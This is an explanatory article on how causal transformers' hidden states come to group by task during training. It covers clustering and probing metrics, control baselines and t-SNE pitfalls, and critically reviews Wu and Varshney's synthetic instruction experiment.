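# How causal transformers come to group their hidden states by task during training

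## Hidden states, tasks and instructions

A causal transformer is a neural network that processes text from left to right and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most large language models are causal transformers. The network turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. The vectors that the layers produce are called hidden states. Each hidden state is a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers have measured the distances between these points to study how a network separates different tasks. They ask whether prompts that call for the same task produce hidden states that are close together, how that arrangement forms during training, and whether it helps the model with prompts outside its training data.

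For example, one task might be to give a country's capital and another to give its continent. Each task has three instructions, and all six prompts end with the same country.

| Capital | Continent |
|---|---|
| State the capital of this country. France | State the continent of this country. France |
| Which capital goes with it? France | Which continent goes with it? France |
| Country in, capital out. France | Country in, continent out. France |

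The next word should be "Paris" in the left column and "Europe" in the right. At any given layer, the word "France" has one hidden state per prompt, which makes six points to compare. They may form two groups of three, one for each task. They may pair off by wording instead, since the two prompts in a row differ by a single word. Or they may lie scattered, with no grouping at all. (With France as the only input, all the prompts for one task also share an answer, so a real test needs other countries too.)

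### From the prompt to the next token

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds two terms to it:

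$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}_i^{\ell}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions. It combines the outputs of several attention heads, each of which computes a weighted sum of the hidden states at positions $j \le i$, with weights that depend on the states themselves. The feed-forward term (FFN) works on position $i$ alone. Information from the instruction can therefore reach the hidden state of "France" only through attention.

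The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask. "Causal" refers to the order of the text, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) treat it as another name for left-to-right in *Speech and Language Processing*. Because of the mask, the hidden states over the instruction contain no information about France, which comes later. Only the last position has access to both the instruction and the country. Its embedding is the same in all six prompts, apart from any position information the model adds, so any other difference between the six hidden states at that position must come from attention to the earlier words.

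After the last layer $L$, the model turns the hidden state at the final position $n$ into a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_n^{L})\big)$$

LN rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, so the score of "Paris" measures how well the rescaled state lines up with the "Paris" row. The softmax converts the scores into probabilities. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out, the model can produce the next token only from this last state, so the state has to contain everything the answer depends on.

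That requirement applies only to the answer, and only at the last layer. A final state that strongly predicted "Paris" would meet it even if the state kept no information about the capital task. In earlier layers, the hidden state of "France" can lack part of the task information, because later layers can still get it from the instruction. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, raise the same difficulty for prompts made of worked examples, which stay accessible at every layer.

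Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, measured up to which layer that access matters. They had four models translate between English and French, and blocked all attention to the instruction and the examples from a chosen layer upwards. When the block began in the early layers, translation quality was close to zero. As they moved its start up through the middle layers, quality rose in steep jumps, some of more than 20 points of BLEU (a score for overlap with a reference translation). It levelled off at around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, at layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM 3B, and between layers 13 and 18 of 32 in LLaMA 7B, with little difference between the base LLaMA model and its chat version. From there on the models no longer needed the instruction and examples, though they still needed the sentence to translate. These layer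 numbers may not carry over to tasks other than translation, but the experiment gives a reason to expect task information at the last positions from the middle layers onwards, and to distrust any statement about "the hidden states" that doesn't specify the layer.

### Training, checkpoints and learning from the prompt

The matrices in these formulas are the model's weights, and training sets them. For a training text $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the usual procedure adjusts the weights to lower

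$$-\sum_{i} \log P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

which is the same as raising the probability of the token that actually came next. No term in this sum refers to a task. If hidden states come to group by task, they do so as a by-product of predicting tokens.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining applies the objective to a very large body of general text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a current open model family, lists pretraining, a shorter midtraining stage and an extension to long texts, followed by supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning is the supervised finetuning stage, in which the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses.

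A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. Researchers can run the six France prompts through a series of checkpoints to see whether the distances change as training proceeds. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with Pythia, a family of open models, using states from pretraining steps such as 256, 512 and 1000. For later stages, *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo and Apertus models whose developers released a checkpoint after each step of post-training. When a paper reports that states "become" grouped, it can mean that they change over training or that they change from layer to layer within a single run of a finished model.

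In-context learning also happens after training. The model infers the task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Hendel and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that pairs "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green", then ends with "Corn", to which a model can answer "Yellow". Much of the evidence about task information in language models comes from prompts like this, which use examples in place of an instruction.

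### Tasks, instructions and task identity

The definitions come from *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (Wu and Varshney, 2025), which studies clustering directly by training a small transformer on artificial instructions. A task is a function $f: X \to Y$ from inputs to outputs, and a mapping is a single input-output pair. For example, the capital task sends France to Paris, and the continent task, which has the same input set, sends France to Europe.

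An instruction $I$ is a text that picks out one such function. If $\tau(I)$ stands for the task that $I$ picks out, the correct output for an input $x$ is

$$y = \tau(I)(x).$$

Many instructions can specify the same task, as each column of the table shows, but each instruction belongs to only one task. If an instruction belonged to two, the same prompt about France could have both "Paris" and "Europe" as correct continuations, and nothing in the text would determine which is meant. Wu and Varshney exclude this case because it makes the problem ill-defined. Ordinary language can be ambiguous ("Where is France?" has several reasonable answers), so experiments on natural instructions have to use unambiguous ones.

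Wu and Varshney also assume that instructions come from instruction distributions, each a source of similarly worded texts, and that one task may have several. A researcher can then test whether instructions for the same task lead to neighbouring hidden states even when their vocabulary and grammar are quite different. The opposite test uses hard examples, which are instructions that differ by one word but call for different tasks. In Wu and Varshney's example, a request for the "initial" letter of a list becomes a different task when "secondary" replaces "initial". The rows of the France table are also hard examples.

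A prompt's task identity is the label for the task it calls for. The experimenter uses this label to score the result, but the model normally gets only the text. The experimenter also decides how specific the labels are, which affects what a result means. For natural instructions, Wu and Varshney gave all tasks in the same broad category one identity, so country-to-capital and location-to-continent were both labelled "Knowledge". Under that labelling, all six France prompts belong to a single task, and a high score would not show whether the model separates capitals from continents.

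### Clustered or scattered

Wu and Varshney consider two hypotheses. Under the first, hidden states for the same task lie close together and form a task cluster, an arrangement they compare to the functional maps neuroscientists have found in the brain. Under the second, the states are scattered, and the transformer has learned some other way to identify the task from them.

The clustering hypothesis is more intuitive. If all three capital prompts produce similar hidden states for "France", the later layers need only one procedure to get to "Paris", and that procedure will also work for a fourth wording with a similar hidden state. Under the scattered hypothesis, the later layers might handle each wording separately, mapping three distant hidden states to the same answer. That would be wasteful, but a network with enough weights could do it.

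Computation in general doesn't require a tidy arrangement either. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is correct, but an observer without the key can see no straightforward structure in any of them. A system can therefore work systematically with information that isn't apparent in its internal states. Lampinen and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned networks tend towards simpler formats. We think scattered states are therefore possible but unlikely to be the default, and the question has to be settled by measurement.

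### Four claims about task states

Papers on this subject move easily between four claims that need different evidence.

- Task states are grouped if, at a given layer, the hidden states of one task lie closer to each other than to those of other tasks.
- The task is readable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, can predict the task identity of prompts it did not train on.
- The model uses the task information if changing that information in the hidden state changes which task the model carries out.
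- Grouping helps generalisation if the arrangement itself makes the model more accurate on prompts outside its training data.

Grouping hidden states by task usually makes the task readable, but a linear probe can still fail because it separates classes with a flat boundary. Suppose the states form four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with the capital task at two opposite corners and the continent task at the other two. Each state's nearest neighbours share its task, but no straight line separates the two tasks.

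Hidden states can also encode a property without grouping by it. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex. It learned both perfectly, and its final layer is a linear classifier that computes both from the same hidden states. Yet the simple feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in those states and the complex one for about 5%. Plotted along their main directions of variation, the states cluster clearly by the simple feature and show almost no order by the complex one. Hidden states in a language model could likewise cluster by wording while differing slightly but consistently by task, which would not fit either of Wu and Varshney's hypotheses well.

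The step from information being readable to the model using it fails more often, and *Learning to Read Out* explains one way this can happen. A probe learns from labels which direction in the hidden-state space separates two answers. The model's own output depends on a direction fixed by its weights, the difference between the two answers' rows in $W_U$. When the two directions do not line up, the hidden states contain the information but the model does not express it. In Pythia-6.9B, hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

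In other cases the information has no detectable effect on the result. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models trained on strings of nested brackets. A probe can recover nesting depth, distance in the bracket structure, and which bracket is currently open from the models' states. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but cutting the attention link to the open bracket made performance collapse.

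The same gap appears for task identity. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares prompts from a navigation task and a boolean task in Qwen3-VL-8B. A full probe distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy, but randomly chosen single directions averaged 82.5%, presumably because the tasks' vocabularies are so different, so the probe's perfect score is weak evidence. The direction with the strongest effect on the model's spatial reasoning distinguished the tasks with only 54% accuracy, close to chance.

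In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that the model has to infer from examples. A linear probe could identify the task from hidden states at tokens throughout the prompt. The researchers then copied hidden states into prompts without examples to see which ones would make the model carry out the task. Only the states at certain tokens did so reliably, chiefly the colon just before the answer. The probe alone could not have shown which states would transfer. States that did not transfer reliably may still matter in their original prompt.

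Task information that a model uses may still not help it with new tasks. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task, where examples call up something the model already knows from pretraining, from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels. Recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, whereas the learning of new mappings did. A model could thus use its task information to select the capital task from those it already knows, yet gain nothing from that information on a task it doesn't know. Unseen prompts can also describe familiar tasks, as they did in Wu and Varshney's experiment, which withheld wordings but supplied every mapping during training. Grouping and accuracy may also rise together over training because both follow from better next-token prediction. To show that the grouping itself helps, an experimenter has to alter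 it and see whether accuracy on unseen prompts changes.

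## How grouping by task is measured

Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers measure how they are grouped by computing a score rather than by looking at them. Wu and Varshney choose a token position and a layer, collect the hidden state there for each prompt, and cluster the states with an algorithm that has no access to the task labels. They then compute the score by comparing the clusters with the labels.

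They measure the hidden state at the input token, such as "France" in the six example prompts. This is the last token before the answer because their artificial data has no colon or other formatting between input and output. They repeat the measurement at every layer and use layer 0, the bare embedding, as a baseline. This baseline works only because different tasks share inputs. If the capital prompts and the continent prompts ended with different countries, the embeddings alone could separate the two tasks.

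The clustering algorithm is k-means. It divides the states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ into $k$ clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert h_i - m_j \rVert^2,$$

where $m_j$ is the mean of the states in cluster $C_j$. The usual procedure starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignment stops changing. It can stop short of the best solution, so the starting centres matter. Wu and Varshney spread them out with a common method, k-means++, and set $k$ to the true number of tasks.

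### Comparing the clusters with the tasks

k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 could turn out to contain either task. Suppose there are eight states, four for each task, and k-means divides them like this:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3 | 1 |
| Continent | 1 | 3 |

F1 is a common score that combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. To calculate a matched F1, we pair each cluster with the task it fits best. Three of the four states in cluster 1 are capital states, so precision is 0.75. Cluster 1 also contains three of the four capital states, so recall is 0.75 too. The other cluster has the same precision and recall, so the matched F1 is 0.75.

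A pairwise F1 counts pairs of states instead. The eight states form 28 pairs, of which 12 share a task, 12 share a cluster and 6 share both. Precision and recall are both 6/12, so the F1 is 0.5. The same formula has given this clustering scores of 0.75 and 0.5, so an F1 means little unless the paper specifies what was counted.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) also uses pairs. It starts from the Rand index (RI), the share of pairs that the clusters and the labels treat alike, either by putting both states together or by keeping them apart. As *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) explains, two unrelated clusterings still agree on some pairs, so the ARI subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

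$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]} = \frac{s - tc/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(t+c) - tc/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $t$ the number that share a task, $c$ the number that share a cluster, and $s$ the number that share both. In the example,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{6 - 144/28}{12 - 144/28} = 0.125.$$

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 when the clusters match the tasks perfectly and averages 0 when states are assigned to clusters at random. It can also be negative. For example, it is −0.17 when two clusters each contain two states from each of two tasks.

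The zero point depends on how random clusterings are drawn. The formula above keeps the number and sizes of the clusters fixed and shuffles their members, a model that *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) describes. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) considers drawing instead from all clusterings with the same number of clusters or from all possible clusterings. With the task labels held fixed, the first would change the example's score to 0.142 and the second to 0.066.

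Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same kind of correction to a different quantity, the information that a state's cluster gives about its task. With $n_{ij}$ states of task $i$ in cluster $j$, $a_i$ states in the task, $b_j$ in the cluster and $n$ overall, the mutual information is

$$I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{n} \log \frac{n\, n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}.$$

*FastAMI* (2023) points out that this quantity tends to grow with the number of clusters, so without correction it scores finer divisions higher. AMI subtracts its average over random shuffles and rescales the result so that a perfect match scores 1.

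| Measure | Score in the example | Average over random shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Matched F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pairwise F1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Rand index | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ARI | 0.125 | 0 |
| AMI | 0.083 | 0 |

The clustering has a matched F1 of 0.75, but 34 of the 70 ways to put four of the eight states in cluster 1 score at least that high. The adjusted measures show much more clearly that the clustering is barely better than chance.

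*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small. Wu and Varshney's synthetic tasks had between one and six instruction distributions each, so the groups are uneven, which favours AMI. They report both measures, along with an F1 that they define only as $2PR/(P+R)$. Their published scores suggest that this is not the pairwise F1. For LLaMA-7B, on 16 natural-language tasks in categories of six, six and four, they report an F1 of 0.959 and an ARI of 0.872. With equal numbers of prompts per task, a pairwise F1 that high would require an ARI above 0.9.

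### Measures that need no clustering algorithm

It is also possible to skip k-means and measure distances between the labelled states directly. The silhouette score compares a state's average distance $a$ to the other states of its own task with its average distance $b$ to the states of the nearest other task:

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average over all states lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means the tasks are hardly separated. The average tests almost directly whether the states fit the definition of a task cluster.

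Nearest-neighbour measures compare each hidden state only with those closest to it. For each unseen prompt, Wu and Varshney find the 10 training prompts with the closest hidden states and calculate the percentage that share its task. They also let the neighbours vote on the output token, which tests whether nearby states indicate the right answer as well as the right task.

A high neighbour percentage is easier to get than a high ARI. If a task's states form five separate clusters, the percentage can still be 100, as long as no cluster contains states from other tasks. The neighbours may also be near-copies of the prompt. Each of Wu and Varshney's instruction distributions supplied ten instructions, which they combined with five mappings, so all ten neighbours of an unseen prompt could come from its own distribution. A stricter measure would exclude that distribution and count only prompts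 with different wording.

A third approach splits the variance of the hidden states into a part within tasks and a part between them:

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert h_i - m_{\tau(i)} \rVert^2 + \sum_{\tau} n_\tau \lVert m_\tau - \bar{h} \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean of all states, $\tau(i)$ is the task of state $i$, and task $\tau$ has $n_\tau$ states with mean $m_\tau$. The within-task term is the k-means objective with tasks in place of clusters. Dividing the between-task term by the total gives the share of variance that the task explains. Random task labels give an average share of $(k-1)/(n-1)$ for $k$ tasks and $n$ states. That is 14% for two tasks and eight states, but negligible with hundreds of states and few tasks.

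The method extends to more than one factor. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of differently biased dice, and treated each source as a task. They split the variance among the task, the current token, an interaction between the two, and a remainder. In the earlier example, an interaction would mean that the shift from the capital state to the continent state differs between France and Japan. In one experiment on sequences from Markov chains, the interaction's share of the explained variance rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last, while the remainder stayed below 8% at every layer. But a small remainder shows only that task and token together account for most of the variance, and most of that could come from the token.

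### When a probe succeeds and k-means fails

A linear probe computes a probability for each task:

$$p(\text{task} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The probe learns the matrix $A$ from the task labels, so it can heavily weight a direction in which the states hardly vary. k-means uses no labels, so its clusters depend mostly on the directions in which the states vary most.

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, and equal numbers of them lie at the four points (±10, ±1). The second coordinate is +1 for the capital task and −1 for the continent task, so a probe that uses its sign always identifies the task correctly. But k-means with two clusters splits the states by the first coordinate, because that puts every state at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster's mean. Splitting them by task would make that squared distance 100.

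| Measure, with many states at each point | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours with the same task | 100% |
| Share of variance between tasks | 1% |
| Silhouette score by task | 0.095 |
| ARI, k-means with two clusters | about 0 |
| ARI, k-means with four clusters | about 0.5 |

If the first coordinate stands for wording, this is the mixed case that fits neither of Wu and Varshney's hypotheses well. The hidden states would look strongly organised by task in a paper that reported only the probe, and not organised by task at all in one that reported only k-means with two clusters.

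Rescaling the states can also affect how k-means groups them. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would move the points to (±1, ±1), where the two ways of splitting them are equally good for k-means, but the probe's accuracy would stay at 100%. Researchers therefore need to report whether and how they rescaled the states when they present a clustering result.

### Control tasks for probes

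A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in probes that identified parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise the words and memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

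| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear probe is nearly as good at memorising random labels. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even without any information about grammar.

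A control for task identity has to assign random labels to something that recurs in the test data. If each instruction got its own random label and the test used only new instructions, no probe could beat chance and the control would be pointless. Giving each instruction distribution one random label would work better. If the states reflect only wording, a probe should learn these labels about as easily as the real tasks, so its selectivity should be close to zero.

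*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks can be trivial and unlike natural language, since a word such as "love" becomes always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its result on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, instead of measuring accuracy. Memorised labels take more bits, and the paper reports that this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

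*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to hidden states. Its probes predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will recover the correct answer when copied. States at earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A similar control for task identity would shuffle the task labels among prompts with the same input, such as "France".

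### An untrained network as a baseline

Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights tests whether training the language model made any difference, whereas random labels test the probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-imaging statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar errors on networks that have learned nothing.

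In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the hidden states of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the researchers fitted the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words in its input, and a probe can often predict a good deal from that information.

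To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher computes the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value just under 0.05. The score can be an ARI as easily as a probe's accuracy.

This baseline matters for task clusters because an untrained transformer also mixes the instruction into the last token's state through attention, so prompts with similar vocabularies could have similar states before any learning. Wu and Varshney's layer-0 baseline can't detect this because it contains no information from the instruction, but their curves over training partly compensate by including epochs when the network had learned very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the hidden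 states as a baseline, but these would be useless for k-means because a rotation doesn't change the distances between them.

### Choices that can raise a score

Setting $k$ to the true number of tasks gives k-means information that would otherwise have to come from the states. This makes a good match more likely, though it doesn't always help (in the four-point example, the wrong number scored higher). It also leaves unclear whether the states themselves form that many clusters. Researchers can address this by running k-means over a range of $k$ and reporting every result, or by choosing the $k$ whose clusters have the best silhouette score, which doesn't require the labels.

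The use of t-SNE is harder to assess. It is a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, and Wu and Varshney applied it before k-means, with three dimensions, "if it benefits the subsequent clustering performance". For each state $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to the other states into neighbour weights

$$p_{j \mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l \ne i} \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_l \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

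and looks for a low-dimensional layout with similar weights. The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count; Wu and Varshney used 10.

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated to begin with. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a perfectly clustered picture can also come from data with almost no separation. This is possible because adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of each t-SNE weight by the same factor, so the weights do not change. For example, if states are at distance 1 within a task and distance 2 between tasks, their silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 96 to the squared distances turns 1 and 4 into 97 and 100, which lowers the silhouette score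 to about 0.015 but leaves the possible t-SNE pictures the same.

t-SNE can hide clusters as well. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by the language model RoBERTa, and added 220 deliberately placed points. That was enough to halve the silhouette score of the picture by topic. They also found that t-SNE tends to draw distant outliers inside ordinary clusters.

Adding a constant to all the squared distances between states doesn't change the t-SNE picture. It also keeps the order of each state's neighbours, so the task groups in the picture have some basis in the original distances. Ignoring the constant may even be useful, because noise in many dimensions pushes all pairs of states apart by similar amounts, and t-SNE can filter some of it out. A high ARI after t-SNE is therefore decent evidence that neighbouring states share a task, but poor evidence that tasks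 are far apart in the original space. Researchers should also report the ARI on the raw states, and decide whether to use t-SNE before seeing the scores. If they use t-SNE for only some checkpoints, part of any rise in ARI during training could come from the change in method. Wu and Varshney's nearest-neighbour percentages avoid this problem because they are computed on the raw states.

If a researcher reports only the best layer, its score may be high partly by chance. With 32 independent layers, each with a 5% chance of passing some threshold without any real grouping, at least one would pass 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower. Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing their layers on held-out data. In a test against randomised networks, the researcher should also take the best layer of each randomised network, so that both sides get the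 same advantage.

Wu and Varshney plot every layer of their synthetic model, but for the trained language models they report only the layer with the best F1. With 8,800 prompts, chance probably added little to those scores. The larger limitation is that one layer's result doesn't show whether the grouping extends through the model or appears in only a few layers.

Clusters are easier to separate when the test covers only a few tasks, and a large number of prompts can hide this. Wu and Varshney trained their model on 50 tasks, but to save computation they measured clustering on 180 prompts from 5 tasks and 315 prompts from 10. Any five tasks may happen to differ in some superficial way, such as a symbol that only one of them uses in its instructions. ARI and AMI correct for prompts landing in the right clusters by chance, but they don't correct for a choice of tasks that happen to be easy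 to separate, and adding prompts from the same five tasks wouldn't help. It would be better to draw many random sets of tasks from the 50 and report how much the score varies between them. Wu and Varshney did include some hard examples in their training subset, which makes the test more demanding.

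## A synthetic instruction-following experiment

Grouping by task is hard to study in natural language because a pretrained model may already have learned the task, and researchers don't control how similar two instructions are. Wu and Varshney avoided both problems by inventing the tasks and the instruction language. They trained a small transformer from scratch on this data and measured its hidden states throughout training. The training data contain every fact the tasks require, whereas for a real task, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, the model would have to learn the alphabet from another source.

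### Building a training sequence

Each task consists of five mappings between symbols. To make a mapping, Wu and Varshney draw two symbols from a vocabulary of 25, one for the input and one for the output. If capital letters stand for these symbols, a task could be

A → F, B → C, C → H, D → A, E → K.

No two tasks share a mapping. Other tasks may also take B as an input, but each maps it to a different output, so the model needs the instruction to find the right output.

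The instructions use a separate vocabulary of 35 symbols, shown here as lower-case letters. Each instruction is a string generated from a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `[dkr]+(mvt)?` matches one or more letters from d, k and r, optionally followed by mvt, so it can produce "kdkmvt", "rrd" or "dmvt". Wu and Varshney generate the patterns at random. Each has one to three operators, such as + and ?, with 3 to 10 symbols per operator. Each pattern defines one distribution of instructions.

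Suppose this pattern belongs to the task above. Joining an instruction, an input and its output gives a training sequence of eight tokens:

k d k m v t B C

Wu and Varshney measure the hidden state at B.

| Pattern | Instruction | Input | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[dkr]+(mvt)?` | k d k m v t | B | C | 1 |
| `[dkr]+(mvt)?` | r r d | B | C | 1 |
| `[hpsw]+` | h p p w | B | C | 1 |
| `[fgj]+(lnq)?` | g j l n q | B | G | 2 |
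| Row 1 with t changed to s | k d k m v s | B | J | 3 |

The prompts for task 1 all have the same correct answer, although the instruction "hppw" shares no letters with the other two. The bottom row is a hard example because its new task keeps the original inputs but has different outputs.

### New instructions, familiar mappings

In the full data set, Wu and Varshney have 50 tasks with one to six patterns each. Combining the ten instructions per pattern with the task's five mappings gives them 7,300 training sequences. They measure clustering on 180 of these, which include hard examples, and on a validation set of 315 sequences with instructions that the model has not seen. (They also mention an average of 152 instruction variants per task, but six patterns of ten instructions make at most 60. Dividing all 7,615 sequences by 50 tasks gives 152, so the figure probably counts sequences.)

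Only the instructions in the validation set are new. The model has already learned in training that B can lead to C, but it has to infer task 1 from a new string such as "drkmvt". Wu and Varshney use three instructions per pattern for validation, which presumably leaves the other seven in the training data, so the pattern behind each new string is familiar.

Testing the model on entirely new patterns would make no sense here. The instructions have no meaning, and Wu and Varshney assign patterns to tasks at random, so the model can learn that `[hpsw]+` belongs to task 1 only from the inputs and outputs that follow the instruction. In natural language, by contrast, a reader who has never seen the wording "Name the seat of government" can still guess that it asks for a capital. If "kdkmvt" and "hppw" lead to similar hidden states, the similarity has to come from what the model learned about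 the mappings, since the strings have nothing in common.

The input symbol alone does little to identify the task. The 50 tasks have 250 mappings between them, so each of the 25 symbols is an input in ten tasks on average, with a different output in each. A model that used only the input symbol would get about 10% of the outputs right, or slightly more if it favoured the tasks with the most instructions.

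Inputs overlap less across tasks in the small sets used to measure clustering. Each task has a one in five chance of using any particular symbol as an input, so among ten randomly chosen tasks about 13% of the inputs would occur in only one task, and among five tasks about 41% would. These percentages would be lower with hard examples, which reuse the original inputs. Some clustering by task could therefore come from the input alone, and the layer-0 curve shows how well k-means can group by task on that basis.

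The model uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 6 layers, 8 attention heads, hidden states of 768 numbers and about 23 million parameters. Wu and Varshney trained it for 200 epochs (complete passes through the training data) with a learning rate of 0.0001. They did not use the task labels in training.

### Clusters form gradually

Wu and Varshney use F1, ARI and AMI to measure how well k-means clusters match tasks. On both the training subset and the validation set, the match improves over many epochs and then levels off at a high value. Higher layers generally score better than lower ones, while layer 0 changes little during training. The improvement must therefore come from information that the layers add to the input symbol.

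Early stopping on validation accuracy selected epoch 51, but the curves continue well beyond that. The clustering scores level off at around the same epoch and then hold steady or improve. The model could instead have later replaced the clusters with a scattered arrangement that worked equally well.

Wu and Varshney conclude that transformers have a strong inductive bias towards clustering, meaning that they tend to learn clustered hidden states even when the data would allow other solutions. The persistence of the clusters supports this for their model and data. But they did not train any other type of network for comparison, so the tendency could also come from gradient-based training in general or from how they built the tasks.

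They also report similar clustering on a test set, but their data table lists only training and validation sets for the synthetic experiment. The main evidence of clustering on unseen instructions therefore comes from the validation set, which they also used to choose the stopping epoch. Using it for both purposes is unlikely to have inflated the clustering scores much, because the scores stay high over a long stretch of training.

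### Hard examples

Clustering by wording alone would group "kdkmvt" with "kdkmvs", even though they call for different tasks. The 180 training sequences used for measurement include hard examples and the instructions they came from. In the 2024 version of the study, Wu and Varshney report an F1 above 0.9 on this set late in training. In the published version, they describe the score only as "significantly high". They conclude that the model mostly separates hard examples from the originals, and that it cannot be grouping prompts by the similarity of their instructions alone.

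However, the F1 covers all 180 sequences, and Wu and Varshney don't state how many of them are hard examples. Suppose there were 15, made from three instructions with five mappings each. If k-means put all 15 in the original task's cluster and everything else in the right place, 165 of the 180 states (92%) would still be correct. An F1 for the hard examples alone would be better evidence.

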